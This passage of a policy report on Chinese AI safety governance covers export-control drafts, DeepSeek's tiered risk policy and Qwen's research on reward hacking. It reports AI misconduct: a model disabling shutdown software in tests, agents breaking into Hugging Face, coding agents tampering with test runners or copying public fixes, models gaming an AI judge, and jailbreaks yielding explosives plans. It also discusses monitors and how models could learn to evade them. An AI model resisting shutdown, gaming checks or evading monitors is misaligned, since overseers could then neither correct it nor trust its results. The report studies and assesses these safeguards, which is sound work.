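None of these is a dangerous-capability evaluation, although the work on guardrails and agents could reduce some of the same risks. Much of the interest in agents comes from OpenClaw, a program that can run commands and open files on its user's computer. It spread so fast in China in early 2026 that the Ministry of State Security issued a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual" for it. TC260 drafted a guide covering everything from installation to removal. This work is relevant to frontier risks because an agent that exceeds its permissions is a small-scale loss of control,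 but the guide does not require anyone to test the underlying model.

Concordia AI expected the group to revise the list of planned standards as one of its first tasks, because the existing list still follows the 2024 framework. In early November 2026, an official at China's top economic planning body said the government was speeding up new safety standards and ethical guidelines, Ding and Anderson report in Business Standard.

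### Xi's speech and China's safety association

Xi gave the keynote at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, his first appearance there in person. Rebecca Arcesati, an analyst at the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writes in DigiChina's *Forum* that the speech contained his first known reference to "loss of control" (*shikong*, 失控) as a risk specific to AI. In January he had applied the idea to future technologies in general. In the keynote he also called for new laws, technical systems to monitor risk, and emergency response mechanisms.

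What Xi meant by control is less clear. In Chinese policy the word can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Arcesati takes Xi's phrase to mean AI systems going wrong, but does not think the speech shows that he shares many AI safety researchers' worry that a capable system might pursue goals its makers never intended. The day before the speech, an essay in the Party's main theory journal treated human control more broadly, as preserving human judgement and power.

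Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China noted that Xi also repeated his support for open-source AI. She expected more testing before release and stricter rules on what companies can release. Her forecast is reasonable, but the speech imposed neither.

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), announced in 2025, has been China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain, France and the United States. Geopolitechs expected a new organisation to take over its international role while the CAC kept to domestic regulation. The World AI Cooperation Organization then launched in Shanghai in July 2026 with 29 founding members. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes its main offer as access to models for developing countries. Providing access is different from testing models or discussing safety with foreign institutes,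 so it is doubtful that the new organisation can simply replace CnAISDA.

### The scholars' draft laws

The best-known proposal for a general AI law is the Model Law of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. Its title has always included the words "expert draft for suggestions", and Cheung and Wang stress that neither the legislature's standing committee nor the State Council, China's cabinet, asked for it. In spring 2026 the academy's scholars outlined the changes they wanted in version 4.0, which would require developers of foundation models, the large general models that others build on, to monitor and assess risks and take technical measures against catastrophes caused by loss of control or cascading failures. The same duties would extend to agents.

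A rival group around the China University of Political Science and Law has also paid more attention to frontier risks, calling in the same period for technical safety standards, early warning and accountability for "extreme risks". Concordia AI sees the two groups converging, since some people now contribute to both. Parliament may still prefer to add AI clauses to existing laws, as it did with the Cybersecurity Law. Concordia AI found no sign of urgency in the 2025 legislative plans.

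Scholars have made more specific proposals on open weights than the state has. At a Supreme People's Court roundtable in May 2026, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed sorting technology into three tiers. Basic open-source technology would need only a filing, frontier technology would need a security assessment and face export controls, and core national-security technology would in principle stay closed. Huang Li, another scholar, wants a list of models that nobody may publish, including any whose weights could help someone work out how to make biological or chemical weapons. Two legal scholars at Tongji University propose setting up a permanent centre to assess open models and judging each model by how far it could spread as well as by its abilities.

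Few people have the hardware to run the largest models on a threatening scale. The United States does, but a senior engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that it already has stronger models. Z.ai benefits from open release, but a regulator might for this reason worry less about a model with 2 trillion parameters than about a small one that runs on a laptop. The Commerce Ministry's draft instead treats larger models as the greater concern.

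### Cyber tools that could not leave China

China controls technology exports through a catalogue with two lists. Technologies on the first list may not be exported under any circumstances, and those on the second, much longer list are restricted, as CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export [July 2025]* (2025) explains. In practice, exporters need a licence for restricted technologies. Recent additions mostly concerned rare earths, magnets and batteries.

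On 16 October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed 40 additions to the technology export catalogue, of which 23 concern AI. The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026), in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）*, counts six bans and 17 restrictions among the 23. The bans cover AI-assisted cyber attacks and AI that generates malicious code and keeps altering it, which helps the code evade scanners. They also cover agents for certain highly sensitive settings. The conditions for these bans refer to critical infrastructure, the defence industry and core government systems.

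AI that helps find vulnerabilities would go on the restricted list, because defenders need it as much as attackers do. A Chinese security company could still sell such a tool abroad with a licence.

The Commerce Ministry told journalists, in answers that IT之家 reprinted, that attack tools could endanger national and common security if non-state actors or malicious entities obtained them, and that AI must always remain under human control. But the draft's ban applies only to exports, so the draft would not stop a company from building an attack tool for use inside China, nor would it require anyone to test a model for such abilities before releasing it there.

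The ban is also hard to apply to general models. Kimi or Qwen may be able to write malware, but neither was built for that. Jincheng Tongda & Neal think it could matter whether a system is made specifically or mainly for sensitive uses, which would probably exempt general models. A cautious company may not want to rely on that. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot have released models with reduced offensive abilities since the proposal.

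### What a "world-leading" model would face

A separate entry would restrict the core technology of the most advanced large models: their weights, important intermediate versions, source code, architecture, and methods for training them and running them faster. Any one of three conditions would be enough, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026):

- training took at least 10²⁶ computing operations
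- the model has at least 2 trillion parameters
- the model is at a "global leading level"

No released Chinese model had met the first condition by 20 October. The largest had used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in training, a fifth of the 10²⁶ threshold. The mixture-of-experts design helps explain the gap. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active parameter for every token of data. Kimi K3.1 Pro activates 104 billion parameters at a time, so it would need roughly 160 trillion tokens to reach the threshold.

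The second condition counts all parameters, active or not. In October, ChinaTalk found four models above the 2 trillion threshold: Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Qwen 3.8. Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 2.8 trillion, is now also above it. Alibaba plans models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). A developer could try to keep a model just under 2 trillion, but the third condition might still cover it.

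That condition covers any model that public evaluations place in the world's top ten for overall performance, a specialised ability, volume of use, safety, training efficiency or another quality. A model could therefore need an export licence because it ranked ninth in the world for safety, which is odd for a safety measure but makes sense for one that protects valuable technology. The draft names no ranking body, and rankings often disagree.

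The draft also controls models according to their training data. It would ban the export of models trained on what Chinese law calls "core data" and restrict the export of those trained on "important data", meaning data whose leak could harm national security, the economy or public safety. The restriction on important data would not apply if that data was legally public, or if it made up no more than 0.1 per cent of the training data and the developer met several safeguards. The Straits Times presents data and size as conditions that must both be met, but Jincheng Tongda & Neal trethe two as separate grounds for control. On the firm's reading, a large enough model would need a licence even if its developer had used no sensitive data.

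### What the draft means for open weights

In its answers, the Commerce Ministry distinguishes between moving technology out of China and letting foreigners use it remotely. The consequences for a restricted model, such as one with 2.8 trillion parameters, would be as follows.

| How the model reaches foreign users | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| The developer's own API, app or website | Not a technology export |
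| A lightweight version on the user's device | Not a technology export |
| New weights published for download | Export, with an automatic licence |
| Installation on the developer's own cloud abroad | Export, automatic licence possible |
| Installation on a foreign customer's servers | Export, licence needed |
| Weights that are already public | Outside the controls |

The ministry says an automatic licence would let a company export almost as soon as it reports. Concordia AI therefore headlined its analysis of the draft "not the end of open weight". Under these rules, Moonshot could publish another very large model with little delay. The ministry also promises easier terms for technology that members of the World AI Cooperation Organization need for joint projects.

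Technology on the banned list could not be exported even with a licence. If officials classified a model as attack technology, its developer could not lawfully publish the weights for foreigners to download. This follows from how the two lists work, but the ministry has not given an example of an open-weight model that the ban would cover.

The additions were still a draft on 17 November, two days after public comment closed, but an interim registration requirement took effect on 16 October. Until the revised catalogue comes into force, companies must register before they export any of the 40 technologies, and must also register exports already under way. The requirement applies when a company sells the technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad or comes under foreign control, and the ministry can add other cases. Companies must judge for themselves whether they are covered. The registration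 form has a field for exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may be aimed at open-source releases.

The draft may encourage developers to publish hastily, because it would exempt technology that is already public. A developer with a large model nearly ready has a reason to release the weights before the final catalogue appears.

### Do Chinese and Western concerns converge?

Some observers think China and the United States are coming to share the same worries about AI. According to a commentary from Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, the heads of American laboratories have begun to speak openly about preparing for artificial general intelligence, and a similar consensus is emerging in China, where DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng and Z.ai's co-founder Tang Jie have both stressed safety evaluation. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, writing for DigiChina,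 says that Chinese leaders used to leave safety to the end of their speeches, but Xi gave it a prominent place.

The texts support this view as far as the list of dangers goes. TC260 has included weapons knowledge and loss of control since 2024, well before Chinese models came close to the frontier, so the interest is not just a reaction to the events of 2026. The draft export controls use the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations as President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which required companies above it to report their safety tests to the government. But the Chinese draft's requirement has little to do with safety. A company above the threshold would need an export licence, which it would get automatically if it gave the model away.

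Other analysts think the vocabulary matters less than the Party's interest in control. The Jamestown Foundation argues that China has consistently promoted a state-centred idea of AI governance abroad. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* adds that people in China's AI industry still focus mostly on chip restrictions, filing and content compliance. The texts also contain plenty of support for this view. The export draft includes controls on technology for China's minority languages, which ChinaTalk groups with the state security measures. Wang ended the September warning with "technological hegemony", accusing other countries of using misleading test reports to discredit foreign AI models and of promoting their own values.

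Political control alone does not explain all of these measures. Kill switches and a ban on exporting malware generators do not censor criticism of the Party. They protect the state and also the hospitals and power stations that depend on the same networks.

Cheung and Wang offer a better explanation of why the draft bans attack tools but allows open models. They argue that Chinese leaders treat sovereignty and economic development as parts of national security. A ministry, a bank or the army can run a model offline on classified data if it has the weights, and no foreign supplier can cut off its access. Chinese leaders can therefore count an open release as a gain for *anquan* (safety or security) even when a foreign researcher sees it as a safety risk.

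The leadership may also be undecided about AI safety. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* says the government has raised the issue but has not made up its mind. Critics cited in ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* expect China to use safety talks as a cover for complaints about American export controls. Speeches and frameworks cannot settle whether the government is concerned, because it gives up nothing by making them. A standard that required Alibaba or Moonshot to test a model for dangerous capabilities before release would be much stronger evidence.

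## Voluntary pledges and company risk policies

China does not require AI developers to test for dangerous capabilities, so how they handle frontier risks depends largely on their own promises. Since 2024 many developers have signed joint pledges, and in December 2026 DeepSeek published a detailed risk policy for its own models. No authority can fine a company for breaking these promises, and outsiders can check only some of them.

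### The joint pledges

In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Zhipu, now Z.ai, was the only Chinese company among the first 16 signatories. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the aim as encouraging companies to identify red lines for worrying capabilities and to plan what they would do if a model crossed one. Signatories promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below the limits they had set. They had until the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, to publish those limits in a safety framework.

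Zhipu missed the deadline for publishing a safety framework. Without one, outsiders could not tell what would make the company withhold a model, though the missed deadline does not show that it ignored the risks. Auditors who grade developers on safety mark them down for lacking a framework.

In December 2024, 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu, signed the AI Safety Commitments of China's AI Industry Alliance (AIIA). They promised to set up teams to manage risk, red-team their models, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about their safety work and support research on frontier risks. Unlike the Seoul commitments, the AIIA's do not require a company to name a level of risk at which it would stop, so a company could release a model that worried its own testers without breaking its promises.

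Openness is the easiest of these promises to check, and the companies' record on it is poor. Chang and Hsiao's *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny* cites a South China Morning Post report, based on unnamed sources, that DeepSeek had assessed the frontier risks of its models but not published the results. According to Actualno's *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* (2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies and found published safety test results for only 3.6 per cent, or about 31.

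In February 2026, 13 companies signed a separate set of commitments on agent safety. These are harder to keep than promises about chatbots, because the damage an agent can do depends on the files, accounts and tools its user connects to it. A company that publishes a model's weights can train the model to respect limits, such as asking before it deletes anything, but it can monitor only the agents it runs itself.

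### Warning lines and red lines

To keep voluntary safety pledges, a company has to decide how much risk is too much. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which gives a method for deciding this. Developers who follow it identify the risks, set thresholds and test the model against them. They then reduce any risk that is too high and keep monitoring the model after release.

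The framework covers misuse, loss of control, accidents and wider harm to society. Its red lines concern cyber attacks, biological threats, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. Each red line has a yellow line below it as an early warning. If a model stays below the yellow line, the developer can release it with ordinary monitoring. A model between the two lines needs stronger safeguards and tighter control over who can use it. If a model crosses a red line, the developer should suspend its development or deployment.

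The yellow line is meant to give developers time to act before a model reaches the red line. If the red line for cyber attacks were a model that lets a beginner shut down a power grid, the yellow line might be a model that can carry out the separate steps of such an attack with an expert's help. A developer that waited for clear proof that a model had crossed the red line might not get it until after thousands of people had downloaded the weights.

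Under the framework, a model's zone depends on its test scores, where it runs and who might misuse it. A model that finds flaws in industrial software is less of a threat on a security company's closed network than as a downloadable file on Hugging Face, so publishing a model's weights can move it into a higher zone.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory uses the framework when it tests other developers' models. DeepSeek's policy refers to the red-line categories in version 2.0, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). DeepSeek sorts its models with its own method, so it has not adopted the whole framework.

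### How DeepSeek's policy works

DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on 3 December 2026. It covers two ways of releasing a model, as downloadable weights and as a service through DeepSeek's website and API, and four risk areas:

- cyber attacks
- chemical and biological risks
- harmful manipulation, such as large-scale persuasion and deception
- loss of control, which includes models that copy or improve themselves and models that people can no longer reliably steer, change or shut down

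In each area, DeepSeek's testers examine what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards in a given channel reduce the risk to an acceptable level (程, 2026, *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*). The distinction between ability and tendency matters most for loss of control, where a model that could deceive its users but shows no inclination to do so differs from one that does deceive them (刘, 2026, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*). For example, a DeepSeek model disabled shutdown software in 39 per cent of tests after a warning, but in only 2 per cent when testers told it to allow the shutdown (The Straits Times, *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*).

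DeepSeek then compares the model with its competitors in each risk area and puts it in one of three tiers for that area. A model that is average overall but very good at hacking is therefore still ranked on its hacking ability, as TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) explains.

| Tier | Capability in the risk area | What DeepSeek must do before publishing the weights |
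|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the applicable safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Carry out a red-line analysis, apply strict safeguards, complete tests without service-layer safeguards, consider a staged release and get the ethics committee's approval |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | Show through a red-line analysis that a safety margin remains, record it internally and get the committee's approval |

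"Frontier" here means the best models that companies offer only through controlled channels, such as an API. A red-line analysis estimates the residual risk, which is the risk left after safeguards, and compares it with the level DeepSeek considers unacceptable. The safety margin is the gap between them.

The estimate has to cover how severe and how likely the harm could be, how uncertain DeepSeek is about both, and the model's marginal and cumulative contributions to the risk. The marginal contribution is usually how much a release adds to what people can already do with existing tools, and the cumulative contribution is usually how much risk builds up over many releases. If DeepSeek finds the residual risk unacceptable, it will not go ahead, and can instead pause the release, choose another version of the model or remove the dangerous capability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线*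 (2026).

Offering a model on DeepSeek's website and publishing its weights require separate approval, so DeepSeek can do the first without the second. Exame (2026) stresses that the policy does not close any particular model. DeepSeek must also run the tests without service-layer safeguards on every model whose weights it plans to publish. At L2, it must prioritize safeguards that still work after release. It can remove dangerous material from the training data and train the model to refuse harmful requests, although users can undo the refusal training.

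An AI ethics committee supervises the policy. It has at least seven members, including a chairperson and two vice-chairpersons, from DeepSeek's management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* adds that the committee can invite outside experts when necessary. DeepSeek probably also had a legal reason to create the committee, because the ethics review measures from spring 2026 require companies to set one up. China's 2023 general rules on science ethics already set a minimum of seven members and also call for members from outside the organisation.

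DeepSeek promises to publish a model card, a short document describing the model, with each release of a general-purpose model. The card must describe the training data and how DeepSeek handled any personal information in it. It must also confirm that DeepSeek assessed the model under the policy, name the risk areas, summarise the test results (including any from outside evaluators) and explain why DeepSeek released the model. After release, DeepSeek will follow public reports and research about its models and accept reports of problems.

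### One model, two channels

Suppose DeepSeek has trained a model called Heron and wants to offer it in both channels. Its testers give Heron a danger score from 0 to 100 in each area, with higher scores meaning a greater ability to cause harm. Real assessments would combine many tests and a good deal of judgement, but single numbers make the steps easier to follow.

| Risk area | Heron | Strongest open-weight model | Frontier | Heron's tier |
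|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry and biology | 41 | 52 | 74 | L1 |
| Cyber attacks | 63 | 58 | 85 | L2 |
| Manipulation | 78 | 60 | 76 | L3 |
| Loss of control | 30 | 37 | 55 | L1 |

DeepSeek first considers the hosted service. The L3 result requires a red-line analysis for manipulation, but the ban on releasing an L3 model without a safety margin applies only to weights. Testers send Heron 200 requests for help with manipulation, such as writing thousands of personal messages to persuade pensioners that their bank is about to collapse. Heron helps with 60 per cent of them without filters and 3 per cent with filters, and DeepSeek can close the account of anyone who keeps trying. After a similar check for cyber attacks, the company decides that the remaining risk is acceptable and launches the service.

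The 60 per cent figure matters most for the decision on the weights. Heron's cyber score puts it in L2, so DeepSeek could publish the weights if the analysis was favourable, the safeguards were in place and the committee agreed. The obstacle is manipulation, for which DeepSeek has set its red line at a model that can run a campaign of mass deception with almost no human help. Heron can write the messages and adapt them to each reader, but a person still has to manage the accounts that send them. Some committee members see this as a safety margin. Others reply that any competent programmer could connect Heron to software that manages accounts. The committee decides that the margin is too uncertain, and DeepSeek does not publish the weights.

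Heron's good results in chemistry and biology cannot change this. The weights are a single file, so DeepSeek cannot publish the model's chemistry knowledge while withholding its ability to persuade pensioners. The highest tier in any area therefore determines the outcome for the whole model.

DeepSeek can still try to make Heron safer, so it retrains the model to be less persuasive. The manipulation score falls to 57, which is below the strongest open-weight model's score and puts Heron in L1 for that area. The cyber score is still 63, so the L2 conditions apply. DeepSeek finishes its red-line analysis, gets the committee's approval and chooses a staged release. It runs the new version as a hosted service for two months while watching for misuse, then publishes the weights.

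The retrained version may be less safe than its score indicates, because someone who downloads it could restore some of the lost ability by training it on examples of successful propaganda. As TechNode and ChinaTechNews describe it, DeepSeek's test without safeguards removes the filters around the model but not the refusals trained into it. In a stricter test, DeepSeek's staff would try to undo the safety training before anyone else could.

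### A yardstick that moves

Now suppose that DeepSeek leaves Heron unchanged, with a manipulation score of 78, and six months later a competitor publishes an open-weight model that scores 80. Heron now scores below the strongest open-weight model, so it drops from L3 to L1 for manipulation, and DeepSeek no longer needs to prove a safety margin for that risk.

A reasonable argument for this is that a criminal who wants to manipulate people can already download the stronger model, so withholding Heron would do little to stop him. OpenAI used similar reasoning in its 2025 Preparedness Framework, which allowed it to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

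The argument is weaker when the two models differ in cost or size. If the competitor's model needs a server that costs hundreds of thousands of dollars and Heron runs on a good laptop, far more people could get the same ability from Heron. A comparison of capabilities alone would miss this. DeepSeek's risk estimate could account for it, since it covers likelihood and cumulative contribution, but the policy does not require a red-line analysis at L1.

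Under this yardstick, a competitor that publishes a dangerous model without testing it raises the level of risk below which DeepSeek can publish with only a normal assessment. If several companies used the same rule, each release could make the next one easier, and the danger could grow even if every company followed its policy. A fixed limit, such as a ban on publishing any model that can help a beginner make a known pathogen more infectious, would not change with competitors' releases. But a fixed limit is hard to define, and a company that was the only one to follow it might lose customers without making anyone safer.

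If other developers of open-weight models followed Alibaba and Tencent in reducing offensive cyber abilities, the strongest open-weight model in that area might stop improving. Because DeepSeek's models are measured against that model, more of them would then reach L2.

Comparing a model with the frontier is also difficult because DeepSeek cannot run the best American models on its own computers, as it can with competitors' open-weight models. It can reach them only through services that often refuse dangerous requests, and a refusal can make a model look less capable than it is. If DeepSeek relied on tests run through these services, it would underestimate the frontier and place some of its own models in L3 too early. This would err on the side of caution, but the company could avoid it by using results that the American laboratories publish themselves.

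For now, the stricter tiers may affect few releases. Kimi K3 trailed the American frontier, and DeepSeek's models compete with both Kimi and the American models. A DeepSeek model that trails Kimi in all four areas needs only the normal assessment. The policy will matter more if DeepSeek catches up, or if one of its models is unusually strong in a single area.

### Who checks the safety margin

The L3 rule would keep a dangerous model off the internet only if DeepSeek judged the safety margin honestly and well. According to Actualno, DeepSeek says its red lines rest mainly on expert judgement and on an international discussion that is still developing. DeepSeek is candid about this, and no laboratory has a reliable formula for the risk of a biological attack. But relying on judgement gives the company a lot of discretion. Two careful experts could reach opposite conclusions from Heron's results,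 and the one who wanted to publish the model could give a defensible reason.

DeepSeek must record the margin, but only internally. ChinaTechNews notes that the company does not promise to publish its full analyses for the most capable models. DeepSeek has good reason to keep some details secret, since a report on how a model helped plan an attack could help an attacker. It could instead show the full analysis to a regulator or an outside evaluator and publish only their verdict.

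The committee approves weight releases at L2 and L3, and its members are all company insiders, including some from the product and operations teams whose work depends on releases. DeepSeek also requires the people who evaluate a model to be independent of those who release it, according to ChinaTechNews. This should make it harder for a manager to have a bad result rewritten before a launch, but the committee can still see the accurate result and approve the release.

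DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI to evaluate at least one model, V4-Pro-0813, independently. Concordia AI published the results on 25 November, eight days before the policy appeared. This is a real improvement on an unpublished internal assessment, though Concordia AI also co-wrote the framework from which DeepSeek took its red-line categories. The evaluation covers only that model and cannot show whether the committee follows the policy when a release is worth a lot of money. Reports on the policy mention no outside audit that would check this.

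刘 doubts that companies will follow rules they wrote themselves when safety and business conflict. 程 also asks, among other things, whether DeepSeek will keep testing without safeguards and how it will measure the margin. The model cards should provide some answers. Anyone will be able to see that DeepSeek has broken its policy if it releases a model whose card lacks the promised statement. If the card says only that the risk is acceptable, without test results that others can repeat, DeepSeek will technically have kept its promise, but outsiders will have little to check.

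程 reports that DeepSeek says its licence and terms of use cover the harms it has identified. But ChinaTechNews says the company publishes its weights mainly under the MIT licence, a short standard text that allows people to use software for any purpose. DeepSeek would have to change the licence or add separate terms to forbid the use of its weights in cyber attacks. Neither would deter a determined criminal, but clear terms would give DeepSeek grounds to act against a company that sold a harmful service.

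The tiers apply to releases, so they would not stop DeepSeek from training a dangerous model or using it inside the company. Liu cites two decisions by American companies that did affect training: OpenAI paused some internal training, and Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January. DeepSeek does promise to protect its models against theft and unauthorised access, which matters for any model it decides not to publish.

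DeepSeek's policy goes well beyond the filing test and the draft export controls. The company has committed to withholding the weights of a frontier-level model unless it can show a safety margin. It was not among the first companies to sign the Seoul commitments, but its policy contains much of what those companies promised to publish, including red lines and a plan for models that come too close to them.

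### Why DeepSeek wants to keep its weights open

DeepSeek presents the policy as a way to continue publishing weights. In its view, the question is usually through which channel and on what conditions to release a model, rather than whether to release it. IT之家 reports that the company still accepts that frontier models may now be able to cause large-scale harm.

It gives several reasons for keeping model weights open. Open weights speed up academic research and help businesses build new products. Outsiders can examine a model's behaviour instead of relying on the developer's description. Organisations can run the model on their own computers and keep their data under local control. Defenders can adapt an open model to their own needs instead of all depending on the same few hosted systems.

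The last reason has the best evidence. Hugging Face used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to investigate the July attack after hosted models had refused to help. If all capable models had been hosted, the company would have had to work more slowly or persuade a supplier to make an exception during an emergency. The argument about outside examination is also sound, but it has limits. Researchers can test the weights as often as they like, but they cannot learn from them what data DeepSeek used or what its own testers found.

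DeepSeek also has commercial reasons to publish. Releasing its model weights for free made it famous and saves it some hardware costs. These interests give the committee a reason to find a safety margin where a more neutral body might not, though they do not make DeepSeek's arguments wrong.

Withholding weights also has drawbacks for users. A hospital that cannot send patient records to an outside server can run a model with downloadable weights on its own machines. If DeepSeek offers its best model only as a hosted service, the hospital will have to use an older one.

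## What developers report in their own technical papers

DeepSeek now promises a model card with each new general-purpose model. Chinese developers already publish technical papers with many of their models, and these papers are the best public record of safety work inside the companies. The papers, read mainly by other engineers, describe how a company built its model and how it compares with rivals. Each company decides how much to include about safety, if anything. Safety test results are rare, as the SemiAnalysis count showed, but some papers contain unflattering admissions about the developer's own model. These are more credible than good scores because a company has little reason to invent them.

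### DeepSeek-R1 in Nature

In September 2025 the journal Nature published DeepSeek's paper on R1. Independent referees had reviewed it, which is unusual for a paper on a commercial language model, and the supplementary material included a safety evaluation. DeepSeek tested R1 on public sets of harmful questions, on its own questions, in many languages, and with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. It rated the model alone as moderately safe, roughly level with the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and as safer when used with DeepSeek's risk control system, which checks conversations for harmful content.

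DeepSeek acknowledged that a jailbreak could get R1 to produce plans for making explosives, and that the model's reasoning ability made such plans more workable. It also acknowledged that anyone could weaken the safeguards by training the published weights further. The moderate rating is therefore the relevant one for people who download R1. The evaluation concentrated on harmful answers and did not measure how far R1 could help someone carry out an entire cyberattack or develop a biological weapon.

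### How Alibaba controls content

In April 2025 Alibaba and the China Electronics Standardization Institute, a standards body under the industry ministry, published a chapter on safety in a seven-part report on language models. According to a summary by AI Safety in China, the safeguards described in the chapter begin in training. Alibaba shows the model examples of good answers, and pairs of answers in which one is better than the other. The company chooses this material to suit Chinese regulations and culture, and the people who label it follow detailed rulebooks.

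Alibaba says it red-teams the model extensively before release. It built a platform called Moyu, which simulates real deployments for attackers and defenders, and a program called RedChain, which generates attacks automatically. RedChain can work in several languages, combine text with other media and spread an attack over several turns of a conversation. To judge this work, outsiders would need to know how many attacks Alibaba tried and how many succeeded.

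The finished service can answer common questions from a library of pre-approved answers. If the library has no suitable answer, software screens both the question and the model's output. Alibaba says its screening wrongly blocks fewer harmless requests than Prompt Guard, an input filter from the American company Meta.

The library complicates outside testing because a researcher who asks the hosted service a sensitive question may get a stored answer and learn nothing about the model. People who download the weights get neither the library nor the screening. Alibaba suggests that licences for open models may need stricter limits on use than ordinary open-source licences, depending on what the model can do.

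AI Safety in China considered this unusually open for a major Chinese developer and found many of the techniques similar to those of Western companies. But most of the work was done to comply with Chinese rules, and the report did not discuss catastrophic risks. The developer later announced safeguards for Qwen4-Max that cover some of these risks.

### Scoring well without doing the task

Alibaba's Qwen team has written in detail about a different problem, reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a task without doing it as intended. Colville recounts the best-known case, from 2016, in which OpenAI researchers trained a program to play a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. They wanted it to finish the race but rewarded it for points. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets repeatedly, and it outscored human players without crossing the finish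 line.

The same tendency is more dangerous in an agent that can use a network. OpenAI identified reward hacking as a primary reason its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

A month earlier, the Qwen team published *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on how to reward coding agents. It describes reward hacking as "not a bug that can be patched but an inevitable consequence" of sustained training towards an imperfect objective. The argument starts from the fact that no program can directly measure whether an agent has done what a person wanted. People leave many requirements unstated, and often notice one is missing only when they see a result that violates it. Developers therefore use a substitute, such as tests that the finished code must pass.

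Reinforcement learning, the method behind most agents, makes any behaviour that earns a high score more likely, including behaviour that passes the tests without giving the person what they wanted. A stronger model finds more ways to do this, so a test that worked for one version may not work for the next.

Each common way of checking an agent's work has a weakness. Software tests are cheap to run and fairly hard to fool, but they cover only a small part of what a user wants. An AI judge is also cheap and can assess more of what the user wants, but a strong model learns to exploit it. Human experts can assess more still and are harder to fool, but no company can have them review every attempt in a large training run.

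The team also cites Rice's theorem, a mathematical result from 1953 that no program can decide, for every other program, whether that program has a given behaviour. This rules out a perfect general checker, but a developer can still build a good checker for a particular kind of task. So "inevitable" means that the problem will keep returning, though the team's own experiments show that a developer can make it much rarer.

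### A monitor for coding agents

The Qwen team makes many training tasks from bugs that programmers have already fixed on GitHub, a website for sharing code. It restores the software to its state before the repair and gives the agent a description of the problem. It then checks the agent's fix with tests that fail on the broken version and pass on the repaired one. Because the original repair is public, an agent can look for it and copy it instead of working out what is wrong.

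To prevent this, the team deleted later changes from the software's history and cut off network access where a task did not need it. It then studied how a model called Qwen-Turbo behaved on the training tasks. The model passed the tests in 60 per cent of all attempts. It passed only 41 per cent of the time when it tampered with the program that runs the tests, but 72 per cent of the time when it retrieved an existing solution, which it did in 4.3 per cent of attempts. Solutions may be easier to find for easier bugs, which could explain some of the higher pass rate. Even so, a reward based only on the tests would encourage the model to copy solutions more often.

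To catch shortcuts, the team used a monitor that reads the record of each attempt, including commands, opened files and website visits. If the record matches a known shortcut, the agent loses part of its reward. After each stage of training, an AI reviewer looks for new shortcuts, and the team adds the recurring ones to the list of known shortcuts.

The table compares Qwen-Turbo trained without and with the monitor on three sets of programming tasks. The figures are percentages of attempts, and "all passes" is the sum of the other two columns.

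| Test set | All passes | Clean passes | Passes using a shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 77.8 → 65.7 | 36.5 → 65.0 | 41.4 → 0.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 74.5 → 67.2 | 50.7 → 66.3 | 23.8 → 0.8 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 54.0 → 50.4 | 33.4 → 50.3 | 20.6 → 0.1 |
| Average | 68.8 → 61.1 | 40.2 → 60.5 | 28.6 → 0.6 |

The monitor lowered the model's score when all passes were counted, including those from shortcuts. A developer that published only this score would have made the cheating version look like the better programmer, although more than half of its passes on SWE-bench Verified came from shortcuts. Coding scores can therefore mislead in any paper that does not count shortcuts separately.

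The fall to 0.6 per cent also needs some caution, because the same monitor was used to penalise shortcuts in training and to count them afterwards. Any shortcut it misses counts as a clean pass, and a model trained against a monitor may learn to avoid detection. Updating the list reduces this risk but cannot remove it. Having people who were not involved in the training read a sample of the clean passes would give better evidence.

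Agents can also game a reward without looking anything up. When an AI judge scored web pages from their source code and screenshots, models learned to write ever longer code to raise their scores. The team replaced that judge with one that tries out the page in a browser and scores what happens. Code length then stayed stable, and scores on test pages were higher.

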